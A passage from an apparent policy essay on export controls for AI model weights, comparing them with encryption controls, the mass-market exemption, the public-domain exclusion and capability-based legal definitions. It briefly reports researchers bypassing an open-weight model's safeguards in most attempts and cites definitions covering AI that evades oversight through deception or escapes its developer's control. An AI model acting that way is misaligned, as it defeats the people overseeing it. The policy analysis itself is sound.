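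The January 2025 rule classified weights as technology, however, and "specially designed" does not generally apply to technology. The corresponding term for technology is "required", which limits control to the portion of the know-how that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level. In the official example, three production methods together make a product that runs at up to 399 MHz, and two more raise it to the controlled speed of 400 MHz, so only the last two are "required". Model A's hacking skill cannot be separated in this way, because the same weights produce both its exploits and its cooking recipes. An official would have to control all of the weights or none of them. The definition of "required" also has no release for general-purpose items.

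Model B's developer built a general assistant, so a purpose test would normally exclude it from control. But if the developer had collected Model A's answers on breaking into computers, the training data would suggest a narrower aim. Once Model B's weights are public, a user can fine-tune a copy for attacks, and that copy would have a separate purpose.

Purpose is easiest to establish for Model C, because its maker built it to design proteins. An entry for models specially designed to create toxins would probably exclude Model C, even if it could design a toxin on request. An entry for models specially designed to create proteins would include it, along with models chemists use to make better enzymes and drugs.

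## Encryption controls and the mass-market exemption

The encryption entry, 5A002, sets two conditions besides the test of a product's main function. The product must use cryptography to keep data confidential, which is a functional definition, and its key must exceed a set length, which is a technical threshold. Wassenaar members agreed on a threshold of 56 bits in 1998 and have not changed it, although nearly every product that uses encryption now exceeds it. Most consumer products are still exported without a licence because a mass-market exemption covers goods sold to the general public. A similar exemption for AI would cover a great deal of the technology, since more than a billion people use AI products.

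### A function and a number

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. BIS's *Crypto for data confidentiality* defines the controlled function as every digital use of cryptography except those on a list, which includes verifying a user's identity, signing a document, detecting whether data has changed, preventing piracy, and handling entertainment, broadcasts or medical records. A games console and a hospital's patient-scheduling system are therefore outside the entry. The definition covers any new use of cryptography until drafters add it to the exceptions.

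Each bit of a key is 0 or 1, so a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. Against a good cipher, an attacker can do little better than try them all, so each added bit doubles the search. Going from 56 bits to 128 multiplies the search by 2^72, or about 4.7×10^21.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1×10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2×10^16 | 2.3 years |
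| 64 bits | 1.8×10^19 | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4×10^38 | 10^22 years |

A thousand such machines could try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours, but would still need 10^19 years to try every 128-bit key. Clustering, which made the limits on computers so hard to enforce, therefore does not make long keys practical to break.

Intelligence agencies cared whether they could read the messages they intercepted, and key length measures that fairly directly. A computer's speed was a much looser proxy for what a weapons laboratory could do with it. But a faster computer costs more to build, while a programmer can lengthen a key at almost no cost. The American rules of 2000 let a company lengthen the key in a product officials had already reviewed if a corporate official certified by letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed.

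The 56-bit figure applies to symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message. Asymmetric ciphers use two related keys, and they need longer ones because attackers can break them faster than by trying every key. BIS's *Key Length* puts the equivalent limits at 512 bits for RSA, the best-known asymmetric cipher, and 112 bits for ciphers based on elliptic curves. Ordinary web browsers now use at least 128 bits for symmetric ciphers, 2,048 for RSA and 256 for elliptic curves.

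### From munition to consumer good

Until 1996 the State Department licensed encryption products as munitions, on the same list as missiles and tanks. According to the technical publisher O'Reilly, the government offered a faster review for products that used RC2 or RC4, ciphers that allowed keys of any length, but in practice this review was for 40-bit keys. By December 1998 an attacker could crack a 40-bit key in a few hours, and typical programs for online commerce used 128 bits or more, according to a news report reposted by the pseudonymous mailing-list user Xena - Warrior Princess (1998).

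In November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) quotes a passage of the order that set aside the foreign availability test in the Export Administration Act of 1979. Clinton determined that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products were available, and that the evidence on availability was too secret for courts to review. Exporters therefore had no right to a release from controls if they proved that a foreign firm sold the same product, though officials could still take foreign products into account.

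The order also justified controlling encryption software by its "functional capacity to encrypt information" rather than by any ideas the code might convey. This distinction was relevant to the court cases about published source code.

The Commerce Department then loosened the control one group of customers at a time. The Bureau of Export Administration's September 1998 rule, *Encryption Items*, allowed keys of any length for banks and other financial institutions in specified countries. Other allowances covered health care, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

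Other Wassenaar members had a simpler system under the arrangement's General Software Note, which exempted mass-market software regardless of key length. In September 1998 the Global Internet Liberty Campaign, a coalition of civil-liberties groups, urged members to keep to that exemption. It argued that cryptography was a defensive technology and that controlling it went against the arrangement's principles.

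That December the 33 members took encryption out of the General Software Note and gave it a note of its own. They freed all products with keys of up to 56 bits. The new mass-market exemption covered hardware as well as software, but only up to 64 bits. In a statement that Ellis (1998) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center circulated the same day, the Commerce Department said the 64-bit cap closed "a significant loophole" and levelled the playing field for exporters. It levelled the field partly by requiring other countries to tighten their rules. Ellis called the result really bad and noted that Finland, Canada and Ireland had already liberalised theirs.

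The German economics ministry described the same meeting as a relaxation of the controls. In a press release translated in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (Kuner, 1998), the ministry welcomed the failure of "certain states" to win special treatment for products with key recovery, a feature that gives the authorities a way to obtain the key. The ministry also said that the 64-bit cap would lapse after two years unless the members agreed to renew it, which the American statement had not mentioned.

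The cap's expiry date proved decisive because the Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus. A single state can normally keep an entry on the list by blocking its removal, but the expiry date meant that a single state could end the cap by blocking its renewal. Harris (1999), in *Wassenaar question*, quoted a Canadian government notice that renewal would need unanimous consent, and correctly predicted that the cap would end in two years. The members agreed on several list changes at the December plenary in Bratislava (2000), and the mass-market exemption has had no limit on key length since.

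By then the United States had changed its own rules. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), in force from 14 January, let companies sell encryption of any key length to foreign individuals and businesses once officials had reviewed the product or 30 days had passed without an objection. Companies could also sell "retail" products, a category much like mass-market ones, to foreign governments. The rules still excluded seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. From then until the end of September, the bureau reviewed 1,077 items with keys longer than 64 bits and classed 65% of them as retail. In fiscal year 2000 it denied nine of 1,094 licence applications for encryption.

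Later rules mostly removed paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) put the Wassenaar change into American law, eighteen months late, and kept a 30-day review for mass-market products with keys over 64 bits. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) ended the 30-day wait for most of these products and the twice-yearly sales reports for less sensitive ones. In September 2016 BIS split the entry, moving code-breaking tools to 5A004 and security products that use no cryptography to 5A003. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) exempted most mass-market products from the annual report in which companies list the products they have classified on their own.

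### The mass-market conditions

The mass-market exemption is Note 3 to the encryption part of the Commerce Control List. Since the 64-bit cap on key length was removed, a finished product has had to meet four conditions to qualify.

1. **The public can buy it freely.** The 2000 text describes sale from stock, without restriction, at retail selling points, whether over the counter, by post, online or by telephone. According to BIS's *Mass market*, officials also weigh the quantity sold, the price, the skill a user needs, the typical customer and whether the supplier turns buyers away. A product sold only to businesses can qualify.
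2. **The user cannot easily change the encryption.** In 2000, companies applying for review had to explain how they had written the product to stop users from altering the cipher, the handling of keys or the range of possible keys.
3. **The user can install it without substantial further help from the supplier.** For the similar "retail" category, the bureau counted a service contract as substantial help but not calls to a help desk.
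4. **The supplier will give the authorities technical details on request.**

BIS explains that some controlled items can move to a lighter entry "based on the way they are sold", and none of the four conditions concerns the strength of the encryption. The lighter entries, 5A992.c and 5D992.c, restrict exports only for anti-terrorism reasons, so products classified there need no licence for most destinations.

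The exemption applies to the product, so once a company has established that its product qualifies, it can sell to thousands of customers without examining each one. Exception ACE, which covers hacking tools, does not allow this.

By 1 February each year, makers of mass-market components, and of certain software that runs on them, must still send BIS a list of what they classified and exported in the previous year. According to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, these are the only mass-market items left in the annual report. If a product uses "non-standard cryptography", which broadly means a cipher that nobody has published or adopted as a standard, the company must submit it for classification and normally wait 30 days. Some products, including high-capacity network equipment and digital forensics tools, cannot use the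 exemption however widely they sell.

### What is left of the entry

A free messaging app for phones, for example, has the controlled function because it encrypts conversations. Its keys are probably 128 or 256 bits long, well over the limit, and its main purpose is communication, so it meets every part of the definition. But because anyone can install the app and nobody can easily alter its encryption, the mass-market note moves it to the less restrictive entry. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the app is not subject to the regulations once the company has classified it and released it as a free download.

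Suppose the company then adapts the app for a foreign ministry. The cipher and key length may be identical, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's current text, the licence exception for encryption does not cover the sale of a version customised for governments to a ministry outside a list of mostly European countries. The company needs a licence for that sale.

The 56-bit threshold does little to distinguish the two versions of the app, because it puts both inside the entry. Other facts separate them, such as who the customer is and whether the supplier tailored the product. For network equipment, the exception uses measures of scale, such as an encrypted data rate of 250 megabits per second for equipment that links distant networks, or encryption for more than 2,500 endpoints in an internet telephone system. These figures can separate a carrier's equipment from a home router, which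 key length cannot do because both use the same ciphers.

The old limit on encryption has survived partly because the exemptions already let consumer products through. Officials had to keep raising the limit on computers as office machines got faster, but they have not had to do the same for encryption. A higher threshold would also achieve little. At 128 bits, the entry would still cover many phones, and at 256 bits it would cover hardly anything and would miss the equipment for foreign governments that officials still want to review.

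The definition is very broad, but exemptions remove nearly everything it covers. Companies still submit the more sensitive products for review, and a copy goes to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, the home of the National Security Agency, so the government learns how those products work before many foreign customers have them. The licence requirement now affects few sales. In the fiscal year 2000 the government approved 842 encryption licences worth about $1.9 billion. In the fiscal year 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration, by then renamed BIS, approved 391 for equipment and technology outside the retail category, worth $28.2 million. Licences fell because companies were using exceptions and exemptions for sales that had once needed a licence, so the drop does not mean that they exported less encryption.

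The entry covers encryption products by default, so the burden falls on exporters to work out whether theirs are exempt. A small software firm must know that the mass-market note exists, read it correctly, and notice if an unusual cipher means it must still request a classification. On the other hand, drafters could not have listed the dangerous encryption products by their technical features, since a criminal's phone and a bank manager's phone use the same cipher.

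### A mass-market exemption for AI

An entry for AI models would face much the same problem if it used a functional definition or a limit on training compute that was not updated, because either would eventually cover ordinary consumer products. Drafters might then follow the encryption note and exempt any model that the public can buy freely, that users cannot easily change, and that works without substantial help from the supplier.

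Supporters of such an exemption could first argue that no government can examine a billion users. A licence requirement for a product that people use to write letters and check homework would be more overbroad than the encryption controls ever were. It would also send customers to any foreign competitors that offered similar products.

The condition on changes by the user is the stronger part of the argument. In the encryption note, it stops a buyer from turning a consumer product into something else. For AI, it would separate online access from possession of the weights, because customers normally can't retrain a model that runs on the developer's servers. The developer can also block a customer, repair a safeguard for everyone at once and show the authorities how the model works. The last of these matches the fourth condition in the encryption note. An exemption with these conditions would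 give developers a commercial reason to keep their most capable models on their own servers.

Existing American law already provides most of this advantage. BIS has not treated remote access to software as an export, so a hosted model needs no exemption unless a government decides to control access. The encryption note also would not cover model weights, because it exempts only hardware and software, and the January 2025 rule classed weights as technology.

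The main objection to a mass-market exemption for AI is that a model's popularity is a poor guide to what it can do. Popularity was a better guide for computers, because the machines that sold by the million were slower than supercomputers. An AI developer, however, can sell the same very capable model to students, banks and laboratories, so the exemption would release the strongest systems along with the weakest. The strongest ciphers likewise became as exportable as any others after the 64-bit cap was removed. But encryption mostly protects its user's own data, as the Global Internet Liberty Campaign stressed, whereas a model that finds flaws in software can help its user break into other people's systems.

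The exemption for encryption also rested on the difficulty of stopping sales. In the bureau's report for 2000, the firm BMC Engineering commented that the control was unenforceable for products sold over the internet, because sellers could not verify who the buyer was. Sellers also had no control over a copy once they had sold it. The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, sees an account, every request, and often a payment. It might not catch a buyer who used a false identity, but it could close the account afterwards. The unenforceability argument is therefore strong for open-weight models, which fail the condition on changes by the user, and much weaker for hosted models, which meet it.

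That condition is also harder to apply to a model than to a cipher. A model's behaviour depends heavily on what the user types, on the tools the user connects, and sometimes on fine-tuning that the developer sells as an online service, whereas typing in a messaging app does not change its cipher. A useful comparison in the encryption rules is the "open cryptographic interface", which lets a customer insert their own cryptography without the manufacturer's help. The licence exception releases products with such an interface only to customers in the favoured countries. A drafter could treat unrestricted fine-tuning the same way without restricting ordinary prompts.

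Under the encryption note, a supplier that turns buyers away weakens its claim to mass-market status. An AI exemption on the same terms would have this effect on careful developers, such as Anthropic when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It would restrict a dangerous model while its developer limited access and release it once the developer began selling it to everyone, so the company rather than the government would decide when the control ended.

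Such a decision would be difficult to reverse. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a 1996 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, warned that if export controls on cryptography ended, most exported information technology might soon include encryption, and the government would find it hard to influence or even monitor those products. Wassenaar members tried once to restore a limit on mass-market encryption, in 1998, and that limit lasted two years.

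On balance, wide sale is a poor reason to exempt a hosted model, and control by the supplier is a better one. Drafters could require supplier control without mentioning sales, but they would still have to exclude models that are dangerous even when users cannot alter them. The licence exception for encryption handles such exclusions by function, putting tools that can attack or disrupt networks under tighter terms than ordinary software. Applying a similar exclusion to a general-purpose model would require someone to test how well it attacks networks.

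### The exemption applied to three models

Suppose an entry covered all three invented models and had an exemption with the same conditions as the encryption note.

| Condition | Model A (general, online only) | Model B (general, open-weight) | Model C (designs proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public can get it freely | Yes, if anyone can open an account | Yes | No, only selected researchers |
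| Users cannot easily change it | Met, unless the developer sells fine-tuning | Not met | Not met |
| Works without substantial help | Yes | Probably, for users with suitable hardware | Uncertain |
| Result | Exempt | Not exempt as a mass-market product | Not exempt |

The exemption would release only Model A, the most capable of the three, even though it can find flaws in software. This result is defensible if A's developer monitors for misuse, but the encryption note does not require monitoring. If the entry also excluded tools for attacking networks, A's status would depend on how well it can attack them.

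Model B fails the mass-market conditions because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them. As published software, it would probably fall outside the controls anyway, so this would make no practical difference.

Model C would need a licence, partly because its distribution is limited. If its maker stopped vetting researchers and put C on a website where anyone could order a protein design, C would meet the same conditions as Model A.

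## Exemptions for published and open-source technology

Model B would escape most controls because anyone can download it. Under what lawyers call the public-domain exclusion, publishing technology or software takes it out of the American regulations altogether, whereas the mass-market exemption only moves a product to a less restrictive entry. The exclusion matters a great deal for AI because the developers of some of the strongest models now publish the weights.

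The current *§ 734.7 Published*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Material qualifies if it is available through a subscription anyone may buy, a public library, an open conference or a public website, though the University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* specifies a site with no access controls. A manuscript or dataset also counts when it is sent to co-authors, journal editors or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the sender intends to make it public if the journal accepts it. Except for encryption and gun-making files, whether material counts as published does not depend on how dangerous it is.

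The rule exists partly to protect free speech. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review, describes it as putting First Amendment values into the regulations. The rule also protects research, since a university could hardly teach foreign students or hold open seminars if every result needed a licence. And a licence requirement cannot stop a foreign laboratory from getting information that is already in a library. This last argument covers only what is already public, while the free speech argument also covers what someone is about to publish.

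### The same code on paper and on disk

In the 1990s the government did not extend the exclusion to encryption software, and three people went to court over it. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the human-readable source code of several ciphers. The department answered that the book was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same listings, which a foreign reader could also have typed in from the book. The department ruled that the disk was a munition, reasoning that each listing was now a separate file that a user could easily turn into a working program.

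Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case. He held that courts could not review what the department put on the munitions list. He added that even if source code was speech, the government was regulating the disk for what it could do in a computer, not for its ideas. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because control over encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department. Commerce kept the distinction between paper and disk, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still excluded the transferred encryption software from its general guidance on publication. By then the relaxation of January 2000 had removed most of the restrictions Karn had challenged.

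Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. It held that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence at their discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. That September the court withdrew the opinion so a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before that happened. A judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

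Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed textbook chapter containing the code, but needed a licence to export the programs in electronic form. The trial judge ruled in 1998 that source code is mainly functional and that the First Amendment did not protect its export. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment does protect source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government may regulate code for its function if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than necessary, and that the government would have to show that the harm was real. The court sent the case back to the trial court because the export rules had changed three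 months earlier.

None of the three cases led to a final ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish code. The Sixth Circuit's opinion still stands, but it binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where the opinion that favoured publishers most has no force.

### An email in place of a licence

The January 2000 rules let anyone post encryption source code online if they emailed the web address, or a copy, to BIS by the time they posted it. They did not have to wait for a reply or check who downloaded the code, so officials could see what was in circulation but could not stop it. In 2021, BIS dropped the email requirement for code that uses standard cryptography, but it still requires the email for non-standard cryptography. Compiled programs, which computers run directly, are also exempt if the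 source code behind them qualifies.

The exception for guns is stricter. A file for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, remains under control even after someone has posted it, if it is ready to insert into a computer-controlled machine tool or a 3D printer. The drafters used the distinction the State Department drew for Karn's disk, between information that a person reads and a file that makes a machine do something. Model weights are closer to the gun file, because a computer can run them and hardly anyone reads them. BIS could in principle add weights as a third exception, but it would have to specify which of many general models the exception covers. Gun files are easier to define because each makes one product.

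### Two exclusions for AI models

Entry 4E091 followed the general rule and excluded published weights. In the January 2025 rule, BIS explained that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. It added that small research groups used open models to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and that small companies had built leading translation tools on them. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said it would keep watching.

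The entry also excluded closed models that the best open model had overtaken, judged by their power in the preamble and by training operations in the legal text. Under the legal text, a closed model trained with F operations was controlled if

F ≥ max(10^26, R)

where R is the number of operations needed to match the best open model with the most efficient published methods. BIS added that R should not decrease when methods improve. R could therefore only rise, and it did so whenever someone published a better model that took more compute to match. Suppose officials had put R at 1.5×10^26. A closed model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations would then have been free, and would have stayed free if a new method halved the compute required the next month. An exporter could rely on official guidance about R or ask BIS for a classification.

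The 1990s limit on computers stayed the same until officials raised it, but this one would have changed automatically with the market, at least above 10^26. The entry would have contained something like the Stanford study's lower bound, the level of performance whose spread nobody can control.

The preamble's version is easier to apply to real models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on one index of test scores. The table assumes that officials used that index, that the entry was in force, and that Anthropic trained each of its Claude models with more than 10^26 operations.

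| Date in 2026 | Event | Licence needed to export the closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, which scores at least 323 but less than 337 | Yes, for Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, which scores at least 337 | Yes, for both |
| 23 October | The Chinese company Moonshot AI offers Kimi K3.1 Pro online only | Yes, for both, since Kimi's weights are still private |
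| 4 November | Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights; the model scores 337 | No longer for Fable 5; still for 5.1, which Kimi only equals |
| 3 December | Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 368 | Yes, for 5.1 and 5.2 |

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records the promise to release the weights by 4 November. The twelve-day wait for the weights matters because the exclusion depends on what people can download. Fable 5 would have been controlled for less than five months, and a Chinese company would have ended the control of an American model by publishing its own. BIS intended this result, since China would gain nothing from Fable 5's weights that it did not already have in Kimi's.

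Publication can be a matter of degree. Moonshot AI distributes the weights of *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* under its own licence, according to the model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers often attach conditions to open weights, such as limits on commercial use. The regulation concerns restrictions on passing the material on, so a model with a limit on commercial use probably still counts as published, while one with a ban on sharing copies would not.

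### How far open models lag

Raschka measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately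 or not, which would raise a model's scores on those tests above its performance on new problems.

| What the estimate measures | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model, December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
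| Public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

These differences expose a weakness in 4E091's second exclusion, which relied on "widely used benchmarks". These benchmarks are mostly public and general, so open models look closest to the frontier on them. A closed model could lose its controlled status because an open model matched its overall score, even if the closed model was still months ahead at breaking into computers, one of the abilities that worried BIS.

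The lag also limits what controls on closed weights can achieve. Once an equally capable model is free to download, a foreign army or criminal group has little reason to want the closed one. On Raschka's figures, if officials took two months to decide on an application, two-thirds of the control's useful life would be over. The real lag may be longer because, as he notes, companies may reach a score privately before releasing a model.

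A delay of a few months can still be useful. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By the end of September, they judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits without human help. Risky Business had already argued in June, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open models made it largely pointless to debate access to Mythos. That seems too strong when defenders were repairing thousands of flaws, but a licence requirement kept in place for years would have been hard to justify.

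### The dispute over publication

Under 4E091, an American developer would have needed a licence, with a presumption of denial, to send its weights to one Swiss bank, but could have published the same weights without one. BIS had justified the presumption by warning that a terrorist group with the weights of an advanced model might keep the model's abilities permanently, yet publication would make the weights immediately available to every such group.

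People who want to narrow the exclusion can now point to actual models. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but British tests support their assessment of how capable open-weight models are. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi, whose weights have been open since November, performed about as well on three simulated networks as Mythos 5, a closed model from June. AISI warns that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also starts from the developer's loss of control, and concludes that export controls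 can work only at the right chokepoints.

AI also weakens the old assumption that published information does little harm by itself. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Few people could have turned those fixes into attacks so cheaply.

Opponents of controls on publication reply that they would be ineffective, since an American licence requirement would not stop Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai from posting weights. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all. Opponents also stress the harm to users, who can run an open model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, adapt it and study how it works. In *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve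 access to open-weight AI models*, Dille (2026) reports the Business Software Alliance's argument that such models lower costs across industries. American policy has so far favoured this side. In *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, Hess (2026) wrote that American open-weight models were reportedly exempt from the government's voluntary review of new models.

Much of this disagreement depends on the model. Ergo is about three months behind Kimi, so requiring a licence to publish Ergo would not have kept any new capability from anyone. The futility argument would fail if an American company published a model stronger than any open one, because nobody abroad could yet download an equal. A control on publication could therefore borrow 4E091's comparison with the best open model and apply only above that level. It would cover few developers and leave most researchers unaffected.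 But it would still require those developers to get permission before publishing, so the constitutional objection would remain.

### Weights as speech, and access as publication

The public-domain exclusion covers both "technology" and "software", so it doesn't matter here whether model weights are technology or software. It is harder to settle whether the First Amendment protects them. The Sixth Circuit held that it protects source code because programmers read code to exchange ideas. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, are 2.8 trillion numbers, and programmers learn little from reading them. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, and publishing a model is a normal way to share a scientific result.

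Under *Junger*, the government could regulate what weights do even if they are speech. Judging by the withdrawn opinion in Bernstein's case, a court might require a licensing system to have firm deadlines, limits on officials' discretion and prompt review by a judge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends such protections regardless. That seems prudent, because adding a deadline is far easier than rebuilding a system that a court has struck down.

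In June 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic hosts on its own servers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggested that the public-domain exclusion might exempt the model because it was so widely available. The exclusion's wording makes this argument difficult, because users could copy the model's answers but not the model itself, so they could not pass it on.

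The publication argument is also hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument, which is that using a model does not "release" it because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. If so, Anthropic had not published the model either. The publication argument works better as a fallback. If Commerce insists that customers receive the model by using it, then a company that lets almost everyone use it has released it to almost everyone. The fallback would not apply to a model offered only to selected customers, as Mythos Preview was.

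A company that sued on 23 June made a related claim, that the model and its answers are "informational materials". Sanctions law protects such materials, but according to the essay, the export regulations do not. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported on 1 July that Commerce had since agreed to lift the controls. If a court accepts that wide access is publication, a developer could end export controls on a hosted model by opening it to the public while keeping the weights private.

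### What the exclusions do to the three models

Model A is unpublished because its users receive only its answers, not its weights. Under the preamble's test, A would no longer be controlled once an open model surpassed it. Model B is open but does not quite match A, so A remains controlled. A slightly better open successor to B would end the control on A's weights, even if A were still much better at finding flaws in software.

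Model B is entirely outside the regulations, so a new entry would not cover it unless BIS also changed the definition of "published". A company could download B, train it further for attacks and keep the result secret. That version would be unpublished, but 4E091 exempted further training of a published model up to a limit, which was at least two and a half times the compute used to train B. Only another entry, such as those on intrusion software, might cover the new version.

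Model C goes to selected researchers, who presumably may not pass it on, so it is unpublished too. It was trained with too little compute for 4E091, but an entry for biological models might cover it. If so, its maker could avoid needing a licence by posting the weights publicly. The maker might not have to post them before sharing C, because sharing material with researchers doing fundamental research can count as publication if the maker intends to make it public later. A maker that wanted to keep C within a small group for safety would have to apply for a licence.

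## Capabilities defined by test results

A phrase such as "able to break into computers" leaves exporters unsure how good a model must be before its weights need a licence. Drafters can fix this by adding a test and a score, as they already do for machine tools. The entry for lathes, for example, uses the published test ISO 230-2. The American list has never had an entry of this kind for AI models, although China's draft list of October 2026 includes scores for AI agents. Since 2023, however, American officials and AI companies have been defining models by their dangerous abilities and looking for ways to measure those abilities.

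### A description without a test

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to report to the government on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing. Part of the definition concerned make-up. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, learn from broad data, generally without human labelling, and work in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples:

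- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception

A model also met the definition if it "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance, regardless of any safeguards its maker had added. This was sensible, since someone who has the weights may be able to train the refusals away, but it makes testing much harder. A tester has to remove the refusals and then try to improve the model before concluding that it lacks a skill. The order did not define "easily". Fine-tuning is so cheap that almost any general model is easy to modify, and testers have to try a modification to find out whether it would bring out a dangerous skill.

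No test existed for the "high levels of performance" mentioned in Executive Order 14110. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. It also directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department defined them, developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences.

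These figures matched the definition badly. Developers had to report a protein model trained with 10^24 operations, although such a model is not trained on broad data and does not work in many contexts. They did not have to report a general model trained with 10^25 operations, even if it could hack at an expert level.

The order used the same kind of substitute for foreign customers who rent American computers to train models that could help with malicious hacking. Until Commerce decided which models those were, a model counted if its training needed more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would need at least a million seconds, about twelve days, to perform that many operations. Neither threshold measures a model's ability to help with hacking. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce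 had replaced the compute figures with a test.

### Danger inside and outside the definition

The *ENFORCE Act*, a 2024 export-control bill in the U.S. Congress that never became law, covered AI systems, including their weights, that exhibit "or could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks. "Foreseeably" is broader than "easily", because a developer can foresee even a difficult modification, such as one that takes a team of specialists and a million dollars. While the 2023 executive order applied a numerical threshold until officials had written the tests, the bill applied its verbal description until Commerce had written regulations. Any licence requirement imposed in the meantime would have left exporters to interpret that description themselves.

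The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, defines a "frontier model" as any general model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and other later training by its developer. It covers dangers separately, under "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The model would have to cause this harm by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

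A developer can therefore tell from its compute records whether the draft covers a model, and considers the model's danger only when deciding what to do about it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also sets a revenue threshold for developers of $50 million a year. The draft has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, catalogue existing tests and check whether they work. This division of labour is reasonable while the tests are unproven. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* identifies training compute as the most common way for laws to define frontier models.

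### The classified test of June 2026

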